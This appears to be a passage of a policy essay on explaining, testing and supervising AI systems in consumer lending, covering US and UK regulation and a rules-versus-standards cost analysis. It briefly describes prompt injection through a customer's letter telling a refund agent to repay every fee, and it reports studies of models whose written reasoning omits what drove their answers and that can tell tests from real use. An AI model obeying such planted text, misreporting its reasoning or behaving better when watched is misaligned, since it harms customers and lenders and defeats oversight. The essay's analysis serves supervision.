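SHAP and LIME are also harder to use with language models. They were designed for separate inputs, such as income and debt, and the text of a letter isn't divided that way. Software can delete words and test whether the rating changes, but if it deletes "never" from "has never missed a payment", the letter describes a different applicant.

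A language model can give different answers about the same file. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and although firms can often switch this off, the answers may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the researcher Horace He asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. They varied because the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. Where the answers first diverged, 992 had "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City". That difference was harmless, but a similar one in a borderline loan file could change the rating. The researcher's fix made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model down, and a customer who rents a model can't install it.

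The lender can still notice when the supplier changes something by rerunning the fixed set of 500 files from the previous section. It first runs the files several times on the current version to measure how much the ratings normally vary. If about 12 ratings usually differ between two runs, and 45 differ after an update, the lender should investigate before it relies on the new version.

A supplier sells one model for thousands of purposes, so its own test results are of limited use to a lender. Good scores in mathematics and programming are weak evidence of how well the model reads a Dutch payslip. The lender therefore has to assess each use separately, including the instructions, the documents and the software that the model can operate.

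### When the system acts

An employee can correct a wrong rating before the lender refuses the loan, but an agent may pay a refund before anyone reads its reasons.

An agent also works in steps, and its mistakes accumulate. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the agent completes a twenty-step task without error only 82 per cent of the time. An explanation of the last step can be accurate and still not reveal the fault. For example, the agent may have postponed a payment because the customer was listed as having lost his job, but that entry was wrong because the agent had misread his email six steps earlier. To find that mistake, an investigator needs a log of everything the agent read and did.

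Customers can also manipulate an agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the customer's documents as text, and doesn't reliably distinguish them. If a customer's letter told the agent in tiny print to refund every fee since 2020, the agent might do it. The lender could easily explain the payment afterwards, but its mistake would have been to let the agent pay that much.

### Asking the model for its reasons

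Unlike a set of decision trees, a language model can write out reasons, and many models now produce pages of reasoning before they answer. A model might write "High risk, because of three payments to a gambling site", much as a loan officer would. Researchers have tested whether such explanations are true, with mixed results.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Claude's misleading accounts were on average longer than its accurate ones, so a supervisor shouldn't take an account's detail as a sign that it is accurate.

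*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used a different test, asking models whether one thing was, say, larger or older than another, then asking again with the two swapped. A model that answers "yes" both times has contradicted itself, however sensible each argument looks. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13 per cent of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in only 0.04 per cent. The same Claude model therefore did very well on this test of its reasoning and badly on another, so a firm could truthfully report whichever result it preferred.

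In the study closest to lending, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants' CVs and added realistic details, such as a description of the employer. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer a candidate's background from the college alone, and their written reasoning did not show this. At Earnest, by contrast, the college's default rate was at least a visible input.

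*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports how often models followed instructions about the wording of their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain term. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 2.7 per cent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 per cent of the time in its final answers. A model that can hardly control its reasoning when asked to probably can't tailor it to please an examiner. But reasoning can omit the main cause of an answer even if nobody has tailored it, and newer models may have more control. Some suppliers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

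Interpretability research looks inside the model instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, which didn't match what they had traced. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyze, while an applicant's bank statements run to thousands of words.

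These methods also require access to the model's internals, which our lender doesn't have. It could ask the supplier to do the work, or use a model whose developer publishes the internals. Access to the internals can help with narrow questions. For example, Karvonen and Marks found the patterns that represented race and gender inside several such models and neutralised them, which usually cut the gap in interview rates to below 1 per cent.

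A supervisor can treat a model's stated reason as a claim to check. An examiner can look up the three gambling payments in the statement, remove them from a copy and run the model twenty times on each version. If the model answers "high risk" 17 times with the payments and 6 times without, the payments clearly affected the rating, though something else in the file may have mattered more.

### Washington after April

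The federal guidance of April 2026 left out generative and agentic AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that bankers had to sort out the problems themselves. Bankers did have a voluntary framework from February with 230 controls for AI in financial services (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

Observers disagreed about what would follow. In a risk report, the OCC had named "lack of explainability" among the governance problems of advanced AI. Goodwin, in *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), took the agencies' plan to request information from banks as a sign that formal guidance was coming. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, thought the regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance, but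 that banks still had to deal with the risks. In July, Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, argued for a lighter touch where AI poses little risk (*Bowman* (Campbell, 2026)).

By September, state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners already had suitable tools.

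### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026, in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The OCC uses that term for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it presumably covers our lender's five-hundred-tree model. AI researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than any human. President Trump had made "super intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term in an executive order signed on 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

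The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance still covers the others. It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Applied to our lender's agent, with invented details, they could look like this:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | The lender's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | It may postpone one payment and refund late fees, but not change an interest rate |
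| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | The lender refunds too much, or a customer in trouble gets no postponement |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment software blocks any refund above 25 euros |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The head of collections reviews its results every week |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Employees can take over the chats within an hour |
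| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Each month, a tester tries to obtain a refund of 26 euros |

The OCC allows banks to rank their systems by possible consequences, how much agency they give the system and how much human oversight there is, "rather than the technical sophistication" involved. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal texts. Older guidelines treat a model's complexity as part of its risk, but under the OCC's ranking, a system that is easy to explain may need the strictest controls.

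Explainability remains one of nine factors in classifying a use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The others include reversibility, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the system's permissions. A bank could therefore put an agent in a low risk tier because it handles small sums and employees can undo its actions, even if nobody can explain its choices. The OCC also acknowledges that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, and that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties.

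All of this is optional for banks. The framework sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most of the framework's sentences about banks use "may" or "could". A bank will probably prepare for questions it knows its examiner may ask, but it could decline to set a refund limit without departing from any federal standard on AI.

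Other recent policies may weaken the framework further. In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026)). An agent that treats some struggling customers worse than others might not cost the bank enough to count as one. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

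### The states' guide

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state supervisors, released a resource for examining AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks (*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026)). Several of the very largest banks have national charters and fall under the OCC.

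Both texts are aids for examiners that sort uses by risk and cover generative AI, which the states included according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Unlike the OCC's framework, the states' text also covers lenders that aren't banks. The states seem to expect more documentation, too. In November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that AI oversight was becoming part of routine state supervision, with expectations for how banks document their use of AI.

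### The case for limits instead of reasons

The OCC's framework focuses mainly on what a system may do, how the bank tests and monitors it, and whether the bank can stop it. There is a good argument that this is enough.

Our lender can calculate the most its agent could lose on refunds. If the payment software blocks refunds above 25 euros and stops after 100 a day, the worst case is 2,500 euros a day, whether the cause is a misread email, a dishonest customer or a bad update from the supplier. The limits have to be in the payment software, because a customer might talk the agent out of a limit that exists only in its instructions. A supervisor can check the limits in a few minutes, for example by attempting a refund of 26 euros, and more conclusively than anyone can check a list of SHAP reasons.

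Firms control their employees in much the same way. A bank doesn't know exactly why a junior employee trusts one customer and doubts another, so it limits what she can approve, requires a second signature for large sums and reviews a sample of her files.

The approach also works when the technology changes. The lender can replace its language model and keep the same limits, while an explanation method designed for the old model might no longer work. Nobody can yet reliably explain why a large language model produced a particular answer, so a strict duty to explain would rule these models out even for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

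### What limits leave out

Limits work best against large and visible errors. Suppose the agent grants a postponement to 60 per cent of the customers who write fluent Dutch and to 35 per cent of equally indebted customers who don't. Each decision is within the agent's permissions, so the limits don't prevent the disparity. Comparing the groups would reveal the gap but not its cause. Spelling might affect the agent's decisions, or the less fluent customers might mention less often that they have lost a job.

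Testing also has limits. If the lender runs 3,000 test conversations without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or up to about 40 serious errors in a month of 40,000 conversations. The model may also be able to tell test conversations from real ones, and may behave better in tests than it does with customers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

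An employee is supposed to catch what the tests miss. Besides the familiar human "in the loop", the OCC describes one "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approvals take almost 17 hours of work a day. Staff will soon approve actions without reading much. They may also trust the model's fluent reasoning, which the Anthropic experiment suggests they shouldn't. The doubts about human review that Alexander reported from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board seem well founded for systems this fast.

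The biggest gap is legal. If the language model's rating leads to a refusal, Regulation B requires the lender to give the applicant the true principal reasons, and the lender can't get those from a spending limit or an off switch.

Limits can probably replace explanations for late-fee refunds, where a mistake is small, quickly noticed and easy to reverse. They are a poor substitute when the lender refuses credit, because wrongful refusals stay hidden.

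### Explanations for the person deciding

According to Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*, Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting comptroller until 2025, wants banks and regulators to move away from academic analysis of language models and towards a more decision-focused approach that uses the models' distinctive features.

For our lender, this could mean starting from the loan officer's decision about whether to accept a "high risk" rating. A language model can show her the lines in the bank statement that it cites, answer her questions about them, and set out the best case for approving the loan. She can check each line herself, so she has evidence for her own decision even if the model's rating had some other cause.

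This might even satisfy Regulation B, which requires the reasons for an employee's decision to come from what she reviewed. It works only if she really decides. If she follows the rating almost every time, the reasons in the letter are only nominally hers, and a European court could well find that the lender "draws strongly" on the model, as lenders did on SCHUFA's score. A supervisor could count how often she disagrees with the rating, and could also have someone plant wrong ratings among her files to see whether she notices.

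Decision-focused explanation also offers little where no person decides, as with most of the agent's 2,000 daily actions.

Our lender could avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to copy facts from the documents, such as a net income of 2,350 euros and three gambling payments in March, and to note where it found each one. A scorecard would then calculate the risk. An employee could check the copied facts in 200 files against the original documents and count the mistakes, and the lender could explain any refusal by adding up the points. The lender would lose whatever else the language model might have found in the letters, some of which may have been useful and some of which the lender may not legally use.

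## Should the regulator define a sufficient explanation or leave it to judgement?

Two competent assessors disagreed about whether our lender passed its own test, because its target didn't say how to count near-ties. A regulator could prevent such disputes by defining a sufficient explanation in advance, including how to count near-ties. Or it could keep the duty general and accept that assessors will sometimes disagree.

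### What each choice costs

Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards. In a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow contrasted a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers have to work out which speed is safe before they can set a limit, but police officers then only have to measure how fast a car is going. A ban on "excessive" speed is easier to write, but drivers, officers and courts must decide what it means each time. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is more likely to be worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

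"Definition" and "judgement" are clearer names for the two options in finance, where supervisors call almost any requirement a standard. Suppose a regulator spends 5 million euros on research, consultation and trials to define a sufficient explanation for consumer credit. Each assessment would then cost the firm and the supervisor a combined 20,000 euros. A general duty that leaves sufficiency to judgement would cost only 0.5 million euros to write, but each assessment would cost 60,000 euros, because the firm pays advisers to guess what the examiner wants and the examiner has to work out each case from scratch.

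| Number of assessments | Definition | Definition, rewritten once | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | €6.00 million | €11.00 million | €3.50 million |
| 113 | €7.26 million | €12.26 million | €7.28 million |
| 238 | €9.76 million | €14.76 million | €14.78 million |
| 500 | €15.00 million | €20.00 million | €30.50 million |

The definition becomes cheaper at the 113th assessment, or at the 238th if a new kind of model forces the regulator to rewrite it once at full cost. The regulator has to repeat this calculation for each use because the number of firms varies. Hundreds of lenders may score consumers, while a handful of banks model loans to shipping companies, so a definition for shipping loans might never save the 5 million it costs.

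These figures exclude the cost of mistakes. If the definition wrongly passes or fails one more system in every 100 than a thoughtful examiner would, and each mistake costs 1 million euros, its advantage shrinks by 10,000 euros per assessment. It then becomes cheaper than judgement only from the 151st assessment. If it makes four more mistakes in every 100 than the examiner, it never becomes cheaper.

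The regulator's incentive to write a definition also depends on who pays for assessments. If firms bear three-quarters of the cost of each one, a definition saves the regulator itself only 10,000 euros per assessment. A regulator that considered only its own budget would leave the standard vague for the first 450 assessments, although everyone together would be better off with a definition from the 113th. This may be part of why thresholds are so rare.

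### What the Dutch interviews found

The interviews behind DNB's 2021 study give the most direct evidence of how banks and supervisors see the question. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports on 13 interviews with 21 employees of two Dutch supervisors and three banks that each have more than a million clients. One of the four researchers, van der Burgt, had written DNB's 2019 principles. The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering, and each bank discussed two of these. The interviewees checked the notes, and all five organisations then discussed the conclusions together.

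The researchers showed both sides the list of ten types of information, and asked which ones a supervisor needs:

| Use | Supervisors | One bank | Another bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Credit risk | 10 | 6 | No second answer |
| Money laundering | 10 | 4 | 9, and 1 in part |

Kuiper and colleagues emphasise the gap between supervisors and banks, but the banks also disagreed with one another. Two of the five bank answers were almost the same as the supervisors'. All five accepted that a supervisor needs to know the principles behind a system's design and how the bank developed and tested it. Three of the five did not think it needed the reasons for a particular outcome, which many people would call the core of explainability. (A bank could think so and still give its customers reasons.)

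The supervisors' answers are not very informative, since they could tick all ten boxes without giving anything up. According to DNB, the banks thought the full list could come across as micromanagement. Kuiper and colleagues also suggest that the bank employees may have known the law less well, and that people may assume very broad requirements because it is hard to turn laws into precise ones for new technology. To define a sufficient explanation, supervisors would have to say which of the ten items, if missing, would lead them to reject a system.

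The study is small and was done before banks widely used language models. Its comparison of the three uses is still helpful because the existing rules differed so much.

In consumer credit, Dutch lending standards limit how much a customer may borrow given her finances. Both sides found these limits clear, and the limits explain most refusals without any analysis of a model. This is good evidence for written rules. But an employee of one supervisor pointed out that a bank could use AI to find loans that fall within the limits and are profitable for the bank but bad for the customer. The people who wrote the limits had not considered this.

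Credit risk had the most detailed rules, set out in the CRR, and the simplest model, a logistic regression with 10 to 15 inputs. The bank's staff thought more advanced AI might perform better, but they dreaded the approval process. A bank must first run such a model alongside the existing one for at least three years, and the first bank to try a new method should expect to wait at least another year and a half for approval.

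For money laundering, DNB neither restricted the type of system nor defined a sufficient explanation, because the contexts varied too much. Banks used their most advanced models in this area, where the supervisor had defined the least, and one bank reported fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases. This doesn't prove that vagueness encourages innovation, because banks also need no prior approval for these models and trained investigators check the alerts (one bank had about 350 analysts). But it does suggest that firms can work under a vague duty when they don't need permission first and an employee catches the errors.

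### What a definition would give firms

If the regulator defined a sufficient explanation, our lender could test its own against that definition before spending money on a model. Participants in the Dutch study gave five reasons why banks were slow to adopt AI, one of which was uncertainty about what the rules or the supervisor would allow. The other reasons, such as unfamiliar explanation methods and traditional models that work well enough, would remain even with a definition.

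Kuiper and colleagues describe a possible chicken-and-egg problem, in which banks don't build a system because they don't know whether the supervisor will allow it, and supervisors can't say what they will allow until they have seen one. A definition could solve this problem, but the regulator would be writing it with little experience, when it is most likely to get it wrong.

A definition would also treat firms more equally. If the definition had counted reasons within 0.2 points of each other as tied, both assessors would have reported 94 per cent and passed our lender. But treating different uses alike can be unfair. A target of 90 per cent may be too low for a model that refuses people automatically and needlessly high for one that only decides which file a loan officer opens first. The regulator can set separate targets, but each distinction adds to the 5 million.

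A lender that fails an assessment can appeal more easily if the standard is a number. Firms can also challenge a supervisor's reading of a general duty, as bunq did when it beat DNB on one point in court, but a small lender might not be able to afford the lawyers.

The most practical argument for a definition may be that good examiners are scarce. Bank staff told the Dutch researchers that supervisors were perhaps less aware of the latest developments in AI. With a definition, a few experts could design the tests once, and ordinary examiners could run them. But an examiner who relies on those tests may miss problems the experts didn't think of, such as a model that depends on phone calls to borrowers already in arrears.

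### What a definition would get wrong

At one of the Dutch banks, an AI system marked mortgages with traffic-light colours for the employees who handled them. The bank kept the details from these employees so that they couldn't game the system. A definition that required a full explanation for every user would have forced the bank to give up this protection. The regulator could have written an exception only if it had foreseen this case.

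Technology also changes quickly, which could make a definition outdated. Interviewees at the banks said that a new explanation method could soon make the current one obsolete, so a definition that named SHAP might not last long. A definition written for each type of system might not last either, because firms keep combining types. A definition of what the reader must be able to learn is much less likely to become outdated. The American duty to give refused applicants reasons, for example, has lasted through several generations of scoring models.

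Firms can comply superficially whether or not the regulator defines a sufficient explanation. Some people worry that a definition would lead firms to do this, as the CFPB evidently did in 2023, when it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form. But a critic in American Banker describes banks that look well controlled because they have an AI committee, a policy against unapproved tools and a list of approved ones, although nobody checks whether employees follow the policy. A performance test is harder to fake than a list of documents. If the regulator requires loan officers to interpret 95 of 100 sample files correctly, the lender can't comply by filling in a form.

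A definition might also stop a firm from using a better system. The banks' money-laundering models are an example of what firms can achieve when nobody has fixed the form of the explanation. But this freedom only helps firms that believe they have it, and several Dutch firms had voluntarily ruled out black boxes.

### What the industry asks for

Banks often complain about unclear rules but seldom ask for strict ones. The 2025 survey by EY and the Institute of International Finance shows that firms want to talk to supervisors about explainability, but it doesn't show what they want supervisors to decide.

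In NVB's *Response to the DNB discussion paper General Principles* (2019), the Dutch banks complained about "overall unclarity" in the legal framework. In the same letter, they asked for flexible principles, argued that no single standard fits all uses, and urged DNB not to write technical specifications for fairness. They wanted DNB to use its principles only for discussion and preferred any guidelines to be set at European or international level. They did welcome a "heatmap" that would vary the requirements with a system's use and importance.

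Two years later, the banks in the interview study said much the same. According to DNB, they did not see the supervisors' approach as an obstacle, wanted joint guidance on the "rules of the game", and preferred principles to strict rules. They also asked how far a human in the loop could lower the requirements. These answers are hard to reconcile with the fact that they also gave uncertainty as a reason for adopting AI slowly.

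British firms disagree about what clarification they want from the regulator. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some members of the industry association saw value in non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems for which there was evidence. Both positions fall well short of support for a binding definition.

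A bank can reasonably make these requests together, because it benefits both from knowing which explanations would certainly pass and from being allowed to use others. The applicants its model refuses might choose differently, but nobody in these consultations asked them.

### Washington and London

American officials, such as Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, have mostly chosen judgement, with a light touch. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance for making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker. Stanley thought the regulators had signalled that generative AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance. If it is, regulators would have to rewrite any definition more than once.

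The critic in American Banker partly agrees, accepting that the old guidance suited statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing down careful banks. But the critic objects that the agencies removed the guidance for language models without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and the bank has to guess which answer will satisfy them. The OCC's November framework has since given national banks more detail about what examiners will ask, but it still doesn't define a sufficient answer.

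The critic also notes that the GAO considered SR 11-7 to be legally a rule, even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. Flexible guidance may therefore not leave firms free. If examiners enforce a loosely worded text as if it were binding, banks have to comply without knowing clearly what it requires.

In Britain, members of parliament pushed the regulator to be more specific. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to avoid blame for harm caused by AI.

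The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label in April (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The FCA replied that its rules on conduct, governance, controls and consumer protection already covered AI. It also pointed to a 2024 update on how these rules apply (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank of England said it would build on its model risk principles during 2026.

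The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October, before the committee's deadline. But LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes them as a help in applying the existing framework, so they don't define a sufficient explanation. Changes to the main rules won't provide a definition soon either. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance leaves two of those rules unchanged: the Consumer Duty (to deliver good outcomes for retail customers) and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable. The law firm does expect the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI.

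Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA was about to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 financial companies. Many of these firms presumably built their systems before they could read the October examples. Some failings may have been obvious without them, but if the FCA punishes a firm for an explanation that was only somewhat too weak, the firm can fairly object that it learned the standard afterwards. The more a regulator relies on judgement, the more it should reserve penalties for clear cases and give other firms time to improve.

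### Options in between

A regulator can define part of a sufficient explanation and leave the rest to judgement. It could sort uses into tiers by risk, as several published assessment schemes do, and set minimum content for each tier. For automatic credit refusals, the minimum might be the true main reasons, a stated comparison group, a repeatability test with a rule for near-ties, and a comparison of refusal rates between groups. An examiner could still ask for more. In 2021, DNB and its partners similarly recommended working out the minimum level and type of explanation for each use.

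If this option cost 1.5 million euros to write and 40,000 euros per assessment, it would be the cheapest choice for a use with roughly 50 to 175 assessments. Judgement would be cheaper below that range, and a full definition above it. However, firms may treat the minimum as all they have to do, and disputes will move to the boundaries between tiers. For example, if loan officers follow the model in 998 of 1,000 cases, the lender will say that the model only advises them, and the supervisor may well say that it makes the decisions.

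Supervisors could also **publish their decisions**. Kaplow noted that when courts follow precedent, their decisions gradually turn a vague standard into something like a rule. If a supervisor published anonymous summaries of which explanations it had accepted or rejected, with the test results, our lender could compare its 81 per cent with earlier cases. The most useful summaries would cover explanations that narrowly failed, which collections of good and poor practice tend to leave out. However, supervisors must usually keep information about firms confidential, and in a market with three large banks, readers would quickly guess which one had failed. Early decisions might also have too much influence, since the supervisor would have made them when it knew the least.

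A **safe harbour** comes closest to what the industry asks for. A firm that follows the listed steps counts as compliant, while a firm that uses another method must show that it works equally well. The AI Act's technical standards are meant to work this way, and American lenders already have two accepted ways of picking reasons from a scorecard. A safe harbour gives cautious firms certainty without banning other methods. But if the listed steps include a method that is consistently wrong, the regulator ends up protecting bad explanations, so it should be able to withdraw the protection for future decisions, with reasonable notice. Examiners must also be willing to accept alternatives, or the listed steps become compulsory in practice.

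**Test environments** let a firm try a system while the supervisor observes, before using it widely. The Dutch banks asked for one in 2021, along with a contact point where they could safely discuss new ideas. The FCA has since set up AI Live Testing. In 2025 it planned two groups of about 5 to 10 firms each and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. This addresses the chicken-and-egg problem because the supervisor sees real systems before it has to say what it will accept. But 10 to 20 firms is few compared with the more than 200 where the FCA reportedly found failings, and firms that volunteer are probably better prepared than most. If the FCA doesn't publish what it learns in enough detail, the participants will know more about its expectations than their competitors do.

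The regulator could also place a **duty on the firm to justify complexity**, as the ECB does for capital models and Rudin proposed for high-stakes decisions. This reduces the number of disputes over whether an explanation is sufficient, though it doesn't define sufficiency. Our lender might decide that preventing 50 more defaults than a good additive model would is not worth a long dispute about SHAP. The duty requires little work from the regulator and puts most of it on the firm that wants the complex system. For a small lender, building a second model properly could cost more than the assessment, so it makes sense to limit the duty to uses in the highest tier.
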